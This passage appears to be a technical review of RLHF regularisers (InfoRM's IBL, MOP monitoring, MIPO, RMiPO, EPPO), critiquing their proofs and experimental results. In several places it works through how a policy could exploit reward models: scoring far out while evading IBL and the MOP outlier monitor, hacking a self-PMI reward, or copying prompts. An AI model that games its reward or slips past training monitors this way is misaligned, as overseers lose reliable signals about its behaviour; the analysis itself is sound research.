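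The KL penalties on a response's tokens add up to a penalty on the whole response, whereas IBL deducts a fixed amount from each response's reward, however often the policy gives that response. So Miao and colleagues are not quite right to describe KL as a constraint on tokens, or IBL as a constraint on the distribution of responses. Reward minus the IBL deduction is itself a reward function. With no KL or entropy term, the best policy would always give the response that scores highest on it, so in theory IBL does nothing to preserve variety.

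The reference model's own responses incur the penalty. In a latent space with 128 dimensions, a typical reference response lies √128 ≈ 11.3 from the centre, because small deviations in many dimensions add up. A policy could lower the penalty by giving only responses near the centre, but this would make it less varied than the reference model, which a KL penalty would discourage.

IBL has a more serious gap for exploits that raise the score but leave the response otherwise normal. Suppose that the score is a linear function of the latent, and that the space is rescaled so that reference responses have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. A response that is five standard deviations out in the direction in which the score rises fastest, and typical in the other 127, has a distance of √(127 + 25) = 12.3. At γ = 0.1, its penalty is only 0.10 higher than that of a typical response. Each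 further step of one standard deviation raises the score by one standard deviation and the penalty by less than γ, so a small γ would never stop the policy from moving further. In practice, InfoRM computes its score with a non-linear network, and real text may not allow a response to move in only this direction, but the calculation shows that IBL mainly penalises responses that are unusual in ways other than their score.

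Changes in the policy's output that don't affect the latent don't increase the penalty. In the earlier example of a biscuit recipe for someone with a nut allergy, if the encoder discards the mention of the allergy, the policy can start to ignore the allergy without increasing the penalty, whereas a KL penalty would increase. Since the reward and the penalty share an encoder, an error in the encoder can affect both.

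PPO partly tests for this weakness, because it trains the policy to find responses with a high score and a small distance. Kwa and colleagues deliberately searched for token sequences that Starling scored too highly, but Miao and colleagues did not run a similar search for bad responses with ordinary latents.

A practical advantage of IBL is that developers don't need to run the reference model during reinforcement learning. The reward model already computes the latent, and they can calculate μ and Σ before training.

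### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

For the main experiment, Miao and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on ShareGPT, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They trained InfoRM on Anthropic's public comparisons, which cover helpfulness and harmlessness, and then ran PPO on an equal number of prompts from each set. They tested the models on held-out prompts from both sets, as well as on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of unsafe requests. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, with the order reversed the second time.

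The first table compares IBL to a KL penalty. Both are used with InfoRM, so only the penalty differs. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for IBL.

| Test prompts | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 50.7 / 33.4 / 15.9 | 51.2 / 31.8 / 17.0 | 62.4 / 20.8 / 16.8 |
| Anthropic-Harmless | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 | 33.3 / 39.5 / 27.2 | 31.6 / 40.9 / 27.5 | 32.0 / 42.0 / 26.0 |
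| AlpacaFarm | 40.6 / 40.8 / 18.6 | 44.8 / 37.5 / 17.7 | 42.7 / 36.5 / 20.8 | 50.2 / 38.6 / 11.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 31.5 / 41.2 / 27.3 | 36.7 / 35.1 / 28.2 | 34.0 / 44.3 / 21.7 | 31.7 / 43.5 / 24.8 |

The second table compares InfoRM with IBL against InfoRM with no penalty.

| Test prompts | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 31.5 / 49.1 / 19.4 | 31.5 / 40.4 / 28.1 | 25.8 / 53.4 / 20.8 |
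| Anthropic-Harmless | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 | 42.0 / 37.7 / 20.3 | 34.8 / 45.6 / 19.6 | 43.6 / 38.5 / 17.9 |
| AlpacaFarm | 28.6 / 43.8 / 27.6 | 30.7 / 45.8 / 23.5 | 34.2 / 44.8 / 21.0 | 25.7 / 52.5 / 21.8 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 41.3 / 40.6 / 18.1 | 45.4 / 30.5 / 24.1 | 36.4 / 45.4 / 18.2 | 42.2 / 40.7 / 17.1 |

On Anthropic-Helpful, IBL's wins exceed its losses by an average of 40 points against KL but only 6 points against no penalty. On Anthropic-Harmless, the lead is smaller against KL (5.5 points) than against no penalty (21 points). The other two datasets show the same pattern. This suggests that the KL penalty made the policy less helpful and more harmless than no penalty did. The evidence is indirect, because Miao and colleagues did not compare the KL runs directly with the unpenalised ones, and preferences between three policies need not be consistent.

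Their results with the standard reward model support half of this reading. On Anthropic-Harmless, InfoRM without a penalty led the standard model without a penalty by 56 to 64 points. Adding a KL penalty to the standard model's run eliminated or nearly eliminated that lead. InfoRM lost by 37.8% to 29.7% with Qwen2.5-7B and lost narrowly with Llama3-8B, although Miao and colleagues say that it consistently outperforms other approaches. On Anthropic-Helpful, adding the KL penalty to the standard model widened InfoRM's lead with the two Llama models and narrowed it with the other two. A KL penalty therefore clearly improved harmlessness under both reward models, but it is less certain that it reduced helpfulness under the standard one.

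Miao and colleagues attribute the KL penalty's drawback to its tight restriction on exploration. A simpler explanation is that a penalty helps only where the reward model fails. They found that InfoRM on its own eliminated visible over-optimisation on helpful prompts but left some on harmful ones. A KL penalty would then mostly limit real improvement on helpful prompts, while on harmful prompts it would also limit exploitation of the reward model. IBL did better on both kinds of prompt because it only lightly penalised good responses whose wording differed from the reference model's.

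If so, IBL's advantage should shrink when over-optimisation is rarer. In a separate experiment with twice as many helpful prompts as harmful ones, the policy with IBL beat the one without it 26.3% to 24.0% on Anthropic-Helpful and 28.5% to 19.8% on Anthropic-Harmless. IBL's lead over no penalty on Anthropic-Harmless was 8.7 points, compared with 15 to 26 points in the main test, which fits this explanation.

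For harmlessness, GPT-4 judged which response people would prefer, including when the request was harmful, so the win rates don't measure how often a policy gives a dangerous answer. The results also don't include human ratings or repeated training runs. These would probably confirm the wide margins on Anthropic-Helpful, but might not confirm leads of four to six points.

### The choice of β

The fairest comparison of two penalties would sweep both weights and compare policies at equal drift. Miao and colleagues chose β from eight values between 0.0001 and 1, "manually adjusting to achieve optimal results", and γ from 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. They do not define "optimal" or report the β used for each result.

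β is very unlikely to have been chosen for helpfulness alone. At β = 0.0001, 100 nats of drift would reduce the reward by only 0.01, so the run should behave almost like one with no penalty. Unpenalised runs nearly matched IBL on Anthropic-Helpful, yet the chosen KL runs lost to it by 34 to 46 points. Either β was a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, or the tuning missed a better value.

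Plotting helpfulness against harmlessness for all eight values of β would show whether IBL reaches combinations that no KL penalty can. It is plausible that IBL does, since it did at least slightly better than both the chosen KL penalty and no penalty on every dataset. But those comparisons cover only two points on the curve. A β between them might have kept most of the improvement in harmlessness and given up much less helpfulness.

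Miao and colleagues also do not report the KL divergence of the trained policies from their reference models, so the penalties cannot be compared at equal KL. The IBL policies may have drifted further by that measure. Extra drift would not count against IBL if it were harmless, but judging that requires tests of abilities outside the reward, such as factual accuracy or performance on old tasks.

They did test how sensitive their own method is to κ and γ, using Llama2-7B, and it worked best with both at 0.1. They tuned κ on Anthropic-Helpful and γ on Anthropic-Harmless, and both datasets also appear in the main results.

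### Counting outliers during training

Developers can also use the same distance to monitor training. If the reference latents follow a d-dimensional normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. In 128 dimensions, 1% of reference responses would have a distance above 13.0. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of the policy's responses beyond a threshold set this way. With a 1% threshold, a MOP near 1% means that the policy's latents look like the reference model's, and a much higher value is a warning sign that they have drifted.

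MOP replaced an earlier measure from the 2024 paper, the Cluster Separation Index. Miao and colleagues computed it by grouping the policy's latents into clusters, measuring the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest reference latent, and adding up the distances weighted by cluster size. In one run with a standard reward model, the index rose sharply between training steps 600 and 700, when outliers first appeared. Its value depends on how many responses developers sample, so it is harder to interpret than a percentage.

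MOP's chi-squared test has a weaker statistical basis than it appears to. Before the test, Miao and colleagues apply an additional mapping that makes over-optimised responses easier to distinguish. They also discard reference responses that lie far from the rest, so that the remaining ones look more like a bell curve. This reduces the estimated spread, so the test may flag more than 1% of ordinary responses. Like IBL, MOP can also miss extreme scores. Under the earlier linear assumptions, a response in 128 dimensions could score six standard deviations above the average and stay below the threshold if it were otherwise typical.

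MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply in runs with a standard reward model, but it stayed low throughout in runs with InfoRM, with or without IBL. For IBL, the low MOP is weak evidence of better responses, because IBL directly penalises the distance that MOP uses. GPT-4 also labelled fewer responses as over-optimised, which is better evidence because its labels were based on the text, not the latents.

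Miao and colleagues used MOP to decide when to stop PPO training of Llama2-7B with a standard reward model. Stopping when MOP indicated over-optimisation produced a policy with a higher win rate than the KL-penalised one on AlpacaFarm and Anthropic-Helpful. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty works like early stopping, so a better-timed stop could plausibly replace it. However, both datasets consist mainly of ordinary requests, on which the KL penalty did worst, so it is unclear whether early stopping would also match the KL penalty on harmful ones.

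### The link to pessimistic reinforcement learning

Miao and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation for IBL's success based on pessimistic reinforcement learning, which assumes that the reward estimate is uncertain and optimises the lowest reward consistent with the data. A policy trained this way gains little from responses whose quality is unclear from the data.

Their argument begins with a score that is linear in some fixed features h of the response, r = θ·h. Preference data give an estimate θ̂, and the true θ lies somewhere in an ellipsoid around it, whose size depends on a constant B and whose shape depends on the data. Features that vary a lot in the data have well-measured weights, and features that hardly vary have uncertain ones. Minimising the score over the ellipsoid gives

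lowest score = θ̂·h − √B × √(hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h)

The second term is a Mahalanobis distance from the origin, where √B corresponds to γ. IBL therefore resembles a penalty for uncertainty in the reward model.

Miao and colleagues call the two equivalent, but their proof requires several assumptions that their own method does not meet. The proof assumes a linear score, while InfoRM computes its score with a non-linear network. It also assumes that the preference data came from the reference model, so that Σ can be computed from reference responses. In the experiments, the preference data were Anthropic's comparisons, and the reference models were Llama, Mistral and Qwen models fine-tuned on ShareGPT. The proof treats the two responses in a pair as independent, although they answer the same prompt. Finally, the derivation gives a distance from the origin, but the proof moves the centre to μ without deriving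 that change.

One step in the proof is wrong even under these assumptions. Pessimistic reinforcement learning uses a single worst-case θ for the policy's average reward, but the proof uses a separate one for each response. Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, with features h and −h. For any single θ, their rewards cancel, so the average is zero and uncertainty about θ doesn't affect it. The proof's formula still lowers both rewards. IBL's objective is therefore a lower bound on the pessimistic one and can be much stricter. The argument gives a good reason to penalise distance in poorly measured directions, but experiments are needed to show that IBL does better than KL.

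### An information bottleneck for reasoning

Lei, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Reasoning via Information Bottleneck*, apply the same principle to the policy's output instead of a reward model. Let X be a mathematics problem, R the reasoning that the policy writes and A the correct answer. Their objective lowers the information between problem and reasoning and raises the information between reasoning and answer:

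minimise I(X;R) − b × I(R;A)

The aim is reasoning that leads to the right answer without depending on incidental details of the problem. The weight b is above 1, so getting the answer right counts for more than compression.

To make this usable, Lei and colleagues assume that training doesn't change the entropy of the reasoning averaged over all problems. Both mutual informations then reduce to conditional entropies, and apart from constants the objective is at most

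b × H(R|X,A) − H(R|X)

The first entropy would require generating reasoning with the correct answer in view, which is slow. With b = 2, the expression for a single token lies between −H_t and H_t, where H_t is the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution. Lei and colleagues write it as λ_t × H_t and replace the unknown λ_t with the negative of the token's advantage, A_t, a standard estimate of how much better that token is than the alternatives. The final method adds one term to the training objective:

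α × sum over tokens of A_t × H_t

The term raises entropy at tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it at tokens with a negative one. In GRPO and DAPO, every token in a response has the same advantage, so the term raises entropy throughout correct responses and lowers it throughout incorrect ones.

The last step does not follow from the theory. The policy writes its reasoning without seeing the answer, so the reasoning is independent of the answer given the problem, and H(R|X,A) equals H(R|X). Lei and colleagues use this equality to prove a generalisation bound. At b = 2 the expression becomes H(R|X), and minimising it would lower entropy equally at every token, regardless of advantage. The advantage weighting is therefore best understood as a separate heuristic. The generalisation bound also relies on a finite value for the KL divergence of a single point from a Gaussian, which is infinite.

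The heuristic may still work. Lei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 17,000 mathematics problems with an automatic checker and tested it on three sets of competition problems, with 32 attempts per problem. The table gives average accuracy at the best checkpoint.

| Algorithm | No entropy term | Plain entropy bonus | Advantage-weighted entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31.5% | 29.5% | 33.7% |
| DAPO | 40.6% | 38.1% | 42.7% |

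No run included a KL penalty towards the reference model, so the results don't show whether a bottleneck does better than KL. They compare one way of controlling entropy with two others, each at a single weight. A plain bonus raised entropy at every token and pushed it very high late in training. The weighted term kept overall entropy close to that of the runs with no entropy term.

Its gains are also uneven across test sets, which the averages don't show. With PPO, accuracy rose on all three sets. With DAPO, nearly all of the improvement came from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 25.4%. That set has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to about two more problems solved. Average accuracy on the other two sets fell slightly when the term was added, from 51.7% to 51.4%.

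## What happens when mutual information between prompt and response is raised?

Training that raises the mutual information between prompt and response has made models better at tailoring answers to individual users. It has also made small models somewhat more accurate on school mathematics and science questions. However, a policy can maximise mutual information by copying the prompt, so the methods need another standard for a good response, such as the reference model's answers or annotators' choices.

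Over-optimised policies often give much the same answer to different prompts, which is a reason to raise the mutual information I(X;Y). The policy that gives a long answer to both the France and the refrigerator questions is an extreme case, and rewarding I(X;Y) would push its answers apart.

### Preference pairs from mismatched prompts

Nam, Li and Jaques (2026), in *Maximizing Mutual Information Between Prompt and Response Improves LLM Performance*, train a model on preference pairs that it writes itself. They call the method Mutual Information Preference Optimization, or MIPO. (An unrelated variant of DPO, described in *Modulated Intervention Preference Optimization (MIPO)* (2024), has the same acronym.)

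For each prompt, MIPO has the model write one response to it and one to a random, unrelated prompt. It labels the first as chosen and the second as rejected, without using a human or a checker, then runs ordinary DPO. If the prompt asks how a refrigerator works, the chosen response is the model's explanation and the rejected one might be its answer about the capital of France.

To see why this contrast estimates PMI, suppose someone sees two responses, a and b, and has to guess which one the model wrote for prompt x. Chosen responses come from π_ref(·|x). Rejected ones come from other prompts, so over many pairs they follow the reference model's average distribution, π̄_ref. The odds that a is the chosen one are

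[π_ref(a|x) / π̄_ref(a)] ÷ [π_ref(b|x) / π̄_ref(b)]

The logarithm of these odds is PMI_ref(x,a) − PMI_ref(x,b). DPO fits the gap between two implicit rewards to exactly this kind of log-odds. With unlimited data, the implicit reward β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] therefore equals the reference model's PMI plus a constant for each prompt, and the optimal policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(PMI_ref(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

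MIPO's optimum is the optimum under a KL penalty with the reference model's PMI as the reward. In the France and refrigerator example, the reference model gives the short answer to the France question and the long answer to the refrigerator question with probability 0.9 each. At β = 1, MIPO's optimum raises both probabilities to 0.988. The mutual information rises from 0.368 to 0.627 nats, close to the maximum of 0.693, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.066 nats.

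The earlier identity linking KL divergence and mutual information shows what this objective rewards:

average PMI_ref − β × average KL(π || π_ref) = (1 + β) × average PMI_ref − β × I(X;Y) − β × KL(π̄ || π̄_ref)

The policy's own mutual information enters MIPO's objective with a minus sign, but MIPO can still raise it indirectly, by rewarding responses that the reference model associates with the prompt. Rewarding it directly would be different, because a policy can increase its own mutual information through responses that the reference would never produce.

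In practice the KL constraint is looser than the formula suggests. It is nearly always clear when a response was written for another prompt, so the labels almost never conflict. β alone then doesn't determine where drift stops, as with ordinary DPO on pairs labelled once. Nam and colleagues' learning curves levelled off after about 6,000 to 7,000 steps.

### Results on personalised answers

For personalisation, MIPO instead raises the mutual information between a description of the user and the response, given the prompt. The chosen response takes the description into account. Nam and colleagues tried three kinds of rejected response: one written for a random user, one written with no description, and a chosen response reused from another pair ("reshuffling").

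They tested five Llama and Qwen models on three datasets. Community Alignment and PRISM contain real people's choices between responses, from which GPT-4o inferred each person's preferences. Multifaceted Bench pairs instructions with synthetic user profiles. A larger model from the same family judged each response against the one the person had chosen. On Multifaceted Bench, it judged against a response by GPT-4o instead. The table gives win rates, including ties, averaged over the three datasets. The untrained model in the first column also gets the user description.

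| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO on the policy's own PMI | PPO on an AI judge's score | SAMI | MIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 76.6 | 77.5 | 78.6 | 73.6 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 79.4 | 84.4 | 78.6 | 86.9 | 89.8 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.3 | 45.1 | 36.3 | 34.5 | 66.1 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 62.9 | 61.1 | 63.3 | 65.5 | 70.6 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.0 | 69.6 | 68.6 | 73.4 | 71.0 | 71.4 |

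Reshuffled MIPO and supervised fine-tuning use the same responses, so comparing them isolates the effect of the contrast. On the four smaller models, reshuffled MIPO beat fine-tuning by 1.8 to 9.4 points. Simply training a model on its own tailored answers did little, so most of the gain comes from learning what distinguishes those answers from others.

Rewarding the policy's own PMI worked much less well. That reward is log π(y|x,c) − log π(y|x), where c is the user description, and the policy can raise it by making its own answer less likely when the description is missing. MIPO computes the contrast from responses by the frozen reference model, and Nam and colleagues suggest that this makes it less prone to reward hacking. On the 7-billion-parameter model, however, the best method was PPO on a judge's score plus the policy's own PMI, which averaged 76.3. A judge of that size may be reliable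 enough to stop the policy from exploiting the PMI term.

Results depended heavily on the type of mismatch. On Multifaceted Bench, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 39.3 untrained, 40.9 when the rejected responses were reshuffled, 56.0 when they were written for random users and 74.6 when they were written without a description. Reshuffled pairs differ in both prompt and user, so a model can tell them apart by topic alone and learn little about users. When Nam and colleagues used strings of random characters as the rejected responses, three of the four smaller models barely improved or got worse. A useful rejected response has to be plausible text that lacks the one property being taught.

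Several features of the evaluation make the scores look better than they are. MIPO's results use whichever type of rejected response scored highest on each test set. Multifaceted Bench has only 84 test prompts, so a single win rate has a standard error of about five points. The judges agreed with human choices more than 90% of the time when ties counted as agreement, but only 63% to 78% when they didn't. Even a small Qwen model that rated almost everything 5 out of 5 scored 100% when ties counted as agreement.

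A separate test with Llama-3.3-70B is more convincing in this respect, because four judges from OpenAI and Google chose directly between MIPO's response and the untrained model's. MIPO won 54% to 62% of these comparisons, a smaller but consistent lead.

MIPO also made responses more varied, as the theory predicts, because responses that reveal more about the user must differ more between users. Self-BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a set of responses has in common, fell on average for all five models. It fell from 0.310 to 0.256 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but only from 0.310 to 0.309 for Qwen2.5-7B. Supervised fine-tuning raised it slightly.

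### Results on mathematics and science questions

On tasks without a user description, MIPO raises the mutual information between the whole prompt and the response. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K and SVAMP, two sets of mathematics problems, and on the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | MIPO | PPO with an answer checker |
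|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.7% | 35.5% | 45.3% | 47.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 71.3% | 76.2% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72.6% | 66.9% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 86.6% | 85.4% | 87.9% | 81.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.7% | 91.5% | 92.2% | 90.4% |

MIPO beat PPO with a checker on four of the five models, although PPO had access to the correct answers. But PPO was probably a poorly tuned baseline, since it made three of them worse. MIPO's gains are between 0.5 and 2.6 points on all but the smallest model. The GSM8K test has 200 problems, so one point there equals two problems.

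PMI doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct, so it is not obvious why accuracy should rise. On multiple-choice questions, one possible reason is that PMI corrects a bias towards particular letters. Suppose a model answers A 45% of the time and B 20% of the time across all questions. On one question where B is correct, it gives A a probability of 45% and B a probability of 40%. B's probability is twice its average, while A's is the same as its average. At β = 1, MIPO's optimum therefore doubles the odds of B relative to A, which makes B the more likely answer.

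This explanation doesn't extend to worked solutions in mathematics, because a wrong solution that uses the numbers in the problem is as specific to that problem as a right one. MIPO may help in mathematics by suppressing responses that stray from the question, which are more common in small models. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 4.7 to 7.5 points for three models and fell by less than a point for the other two.

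Nam and colleagues also found that MIPO made models more confident in their correct multiple-choice answers. The formula for the optimum explains this too. If two answers are equally common on average, the one the reference model prefers for this question has the higher PMI, and training strengthens that preference. The same effect would make a model more confident in a wrong answer it already preferred.

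### Written principles and responses

SAMI (self-supervised alignment with mutual information), which Fränken and colleagues proposed in 2024, raises the mutual information between a written principle and the response, given the prompt. Nam and colleagues describe its loss as a symmetric version of InfoNCE, in which one term contrasts the principles that could have produced a fixed response and the other contrasts responses under a fixed principle.

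Suppose the policy gives a short answer with probability 0.8 under the principle "be brief" and 0.3 under "be thorough". For the short answer, the first term uses the share 0.8/(0.8 + 0.3) = 0.73, which training pushes towards 1. The short answer's PMI with "be brief" is the log of this share divided by 0.5, the probability from an even guess between the two principles, which gives log(0.73 × 2) = 0.375 nats. The second term compares the short answer's probability with the long one's under "be brief" and gives 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8.

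In the personalisation tests, where user descriptions replaced principles, SAMI did about as well as MIPO. Their averages differ by at most 1.2 points on four of the five models, which is less than the advantage MIPO might get from choosing the best type of rejected response. MIPO's clearest practical advantage is that it also works when the prompt can't be separated into a question and a principle, as in mathematics.

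ENIGMA combines a SAMI-style objective with policy optimisation and a penalty on changes in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that its layers pass to each other. The mutual-information term makes responses depend more on the principles. The hidden-state penalty discourages an odd response only if producing it also changes the hidden states, so it may not constrain responses as a KL penalty does.

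### PMI as a margin

RMiPO, which Liao and colleagues developed, starts from human or AI preference labels and uses PMI to decide how much each pair should affect training. Its loss is

−log sigmoid(β × [log π(y_c|x)/L_c − log π(y_r|x)/L_r] − γ)

where L_c and L_r are the lengths of the two responses in tokens. This is SimPO's loss, except that SimPO uses one margin γ for all pairs. There is no reference model, so β scales the log probabilities and is not the weight on a KL penalty. RMiPO computes the margin from the gap between the two responses' PMIs:

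γ = 0.3 + 1.3 × exp(−max(0, PMI(y_c|x) − PMI(y_r|x)))

Liao and colleagues prefer PMI to log probability because log probability favours stock phrases such as "That's a great question", which are likely after any prompt even when they have little to do with it. PMI subtracts the response's log probability without the prompt, which removes most of this advantage.

Suppose both responses have 100 tokens. The chosen one has a log probability of −80 with the prompt and −120 without it, so its PMI is 40 nats. The rejected one has log probabilities of −90 and −129, so its PMI is 39 nats. The gap is 1 nat and the margin is 0.78. RMiPO sets β = 2, so the difference in average log probability, multiplied by β, is 2 × (−0.8 + 0.9) = 0.2. This is well below the margin, so the pair still has a large effect on the policy. The table shows how that effect, measured as 1 minus the value of the sigmoid, would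 change with the PMI gap.

| PMI gap | Margin γ | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or below | 1.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 nat | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| 5 nats | 0.31 | 0.53 |

RMiPO therefore trains hardest on pairs in which the chosen response is no more specific to the prompt than the rejected one. Whether this raises I(X;Y) depends on why the gap is small. If the chosen response is a good answer that the policy hasn't learned to connect with the prompt, training strengthens the connection. If annotators chose a generic response over a specific one, RMiPO pushes the policy towards the generic response more strongly than it would if the gap were large.

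The margin also changes only over a narrow range of PMI gaps. PMIs of whole responses can easily differ by tens of nats, which would put nearly every pair at one end of the scale. But Liao and colleagues report that the margins for Llama-3-8B-Instruct peak near 1.4, which corresponds to a PMI gap of 0.17 nats. A gap that small would be more natural for a per-token average, although the paper describes PMI as computed over the full sequence.

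On AlpacaEval 2, with scores corrected for length, RMiPO beat DPO and SimPO in all four settings. SimPER, which has neither a PMI term nor a margin, scored almost the same as RMiPO.

| Starting model | DPO | SimPO | SimPER | RMiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 22.4 | 22.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 38.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 25.2 | 25.2 |
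| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 48.5 | 49.1 |

RMiPO's lead over DPO is probably exaggerated, because DPO's scores on the two Llama models are the same ones that made TR-DPO look better than it was. Against Yuan and colleagues' better-tuned DPO run on the Base model, the lead would shrink from 7.0 points to 0.9.

The ablations give better evidence about PMI itself. Removing it from the full method lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's scores on all six benchmarks tested, by 1.2 points on average. Widening the range of the margin from 1.0–1.2 to 0–2 raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 score from 47.5 to 50.4, so giving PMI more influence seems to help. The limits of the range are therefore worth tuning, although Liao and colleagues present RMiPO as a way to avoid tuning.

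RMiPO has no reference model to keep the policy close to its starting point, which saves memory (peak use was about 62% of the GPU's capacity, against 82% for DPO). The RMiPO experiments did not measure drift from the starting model, so they can't show whether the method gets more quality from the same amount of drift or drifts further.

### Energy loss in the final layer

A third approach tries to stop mutual information from falling. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which shares some authors with InfoRM, defines the energy of a hidden state as its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. A layer's energy loss is the energy of its input minus the energy of its output, averaged over the tokens of a response. If a layer receives (3, −4, 2) and outputs (2, −1, 1) for one token, its energy loss for that token is 9 − 4 = 5.

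Energy loss in the final layer rose steadily during PPO in every model they examined. It rose most in responses that GPT-4 labelled as over-optimised. Their method, EPPO, subtracts the change from the reward:

r(x,y) − η × |energy loss of the policy − energy loss of the reference model|

Developers can compute the reference model's value before training by running that model on the same prompt. The penalty restricts one number per response and leaves the policy free to change its wording in any way that doesn't affect that number.

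### Does the theorem support the penalty?

Miao and colleagues justify the penalty with a theorem that bounds the mutual information between prompt and response. With ΔE for the energy loss of a layer, it states that

I(X;Y) ≤ (1/2σ²) × average of (ΔE + α)² + log √(2πσ²)

where σ is a positive constant and α is the layer's average output energy minus its average input energy. They conclude that a rise in energy loss lowers the bound, as long as the energy loss stays below −α.

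By this definition, −α is the average energy loss. The average of (ΔE + α)² is therefore the variance of the energy loss, which doesn't depend on the average level. Suppose two prompts have energy losses of 10 and 14. The variance is 4. If training adds 20 to both, the variance is still 4 and the bound is unchanged. Yet Miao and colleagues observed a rise in the average during training.

The condition in Miao and colleagues' corollary also excludes the cases that matter most, over-optimised responses, because their energy loss is unusually high. When a prompt's energy loss is below the average, an increase brings it closer to the average and lowers the bound, but when it is already above the average, an increase raises the bound. They acknowledge that the effect above the threshold is an open question, but they don't mention that the threshold is the average.

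The theorem also can't hold for every positive σ, although being positive is the only condition it places on the constant. Suppose two equally common prompts have the same energy loss and different responses. The mutual information is 0.693 nats and the variance is zero. At σ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.226 nats, so the inequality fails. In this example, it holds only if σ is at least 0.8, and then the constant term alone satisfies it, whatever the energy loss.

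A second theorem in the paper, which bounds mutual information by the energy of the final layer's output, has a more plausible mechanism. A model computes its score for each next token as a weighted sum of the entries in the last hidden state. If those entries are all close to zero, the scores are too, and the next-token distribution can hardly vary with the prompt. However, Llama and Mistral models rescale the hidden state before computing the scores, so this reasoning applies to them only if the energy is measured after rescaling.

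The measurements support a link that the first theorem doesn't establish. Miao and colleagues compared how well each model predicts a response with and without its context, which is close to PMI with an empty prompt as the baseline. In three models, responses with very high energy loss depended less on their context. This is only a correlation. Energy loss and context dependence could both change because the policy learns a few patterns that the reward model favours.

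### EPPO against KL and length penalties

The experiments used much the same set-up as the InfoRM tests but added a summarisation dataset, TL;DR. GPT-4 compared responses from EPPO with those from KL-penalised PPO. Each cell gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for EPPO.

| Test prompts | Llama3-8B | Llama2-7B | Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Helpful | 59 / 30 / 11 | 49 / 29 / 22 | 38 / 36 / 26 | 59 / 29 / 12 |
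| Anthropic-Harmless | 46 / 33 / 21 | 56 / 23 / 21 | 36 / 30 / 34 | 46 / 31 / 23 |
| AlpacaFarm | 51 / 29 / 20 | 41 / 33 / 26 | 41 / 38 / 21 | 47 / 36 / 17 |
| TL;DR | 57 / 25 / 18 | 55 / 28 / 17 | 49 / 30 / 21 | 51 / 34 / 15 |

EPPO won more comparisons than it lost in all 16 cases, though its lead on Mistral's harmlessness prompts was only two points. Its lead over PPO with a length penalty ranged from 14 to 60 points. During training, the win rate of unpenalised PPO over the starting model eventually fell sharply. The length penalty reduced this fall but did not prevent it. The KL penalty prevented the fall but limited the improvement, while EPPO kept improving.

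With Llama3-8B, EPPO also beat PPO on InfoRM's reward by 13 to 28 points. Combining EPPO with InfoRM gave a larger lead over InfoRM alone, of 22 to 45 points. The two methods therefore seem to correct partly different errors, which is plausible because InfoRM changes the reward model and EPPO restricts the policy.

These results make energy loss a promising quantity to penalise, whether or not the theorem holds. The experiments never reward or penalise mutual information directly, so they are not evidence about it. Miao and colleagues compared several weights for the KL penalty, which is fairer than relying on one, but their main results rank policies by win rate, not by quality at equal drift. The InfoRM tests also lack a comparison at equal drift.

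### Copying the prompt

Mutual information depends only on how well the response identifies the prompt. If the policy instead usually gave the long answer to the France question and the short one to the refrigerator question, its mutual information would still be 0.368 nats, although most answers would be the wrong length. With 10,000 equally common prompts, the maximum mutual information is log 10,000 = 9.21 nats. A policy can reach it by repeating each prompt word for word, or by giving every prompt the same useless answer with a different serial number added.

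Eccentric answers can raise mutual information as well as useful ones. If the policy answers every question in a style that it uses for no other, each response identifies its prompt, but the reader gains nothing. Rewarding mutual information also rewards repeating the user's opinion, which a mutual-information penalty discourages.

MIPO's reliance on the reference model protects against much of this. For the swapped policy, the reference's PMI averages −1.39 nats and the KL divergence is 1.76 nats, so both parts of the objective lower its score. Copying is a harder case, because a copy is specific to its prompt. Suppose there are 10,000 prompts, and the reference model responds to one of them as follows.

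| Response | π_ref | PMI_ref | π* at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer specific to the prompt | 0.500 | 9.21 | 0.998 |
| Generic answer, equally likely after every prompt | 0.499 | 0 | 0.0001 |
| Copy of the prompt | 0.001 | 9.21 | 0.002 |

The generic answer almost disappears. The copy and the specific answer have the same PMI, so the copy remains 500 times less likely than the specific answer at any β. MIPO's optimum therefore rarely copies if the reference model rarely does.

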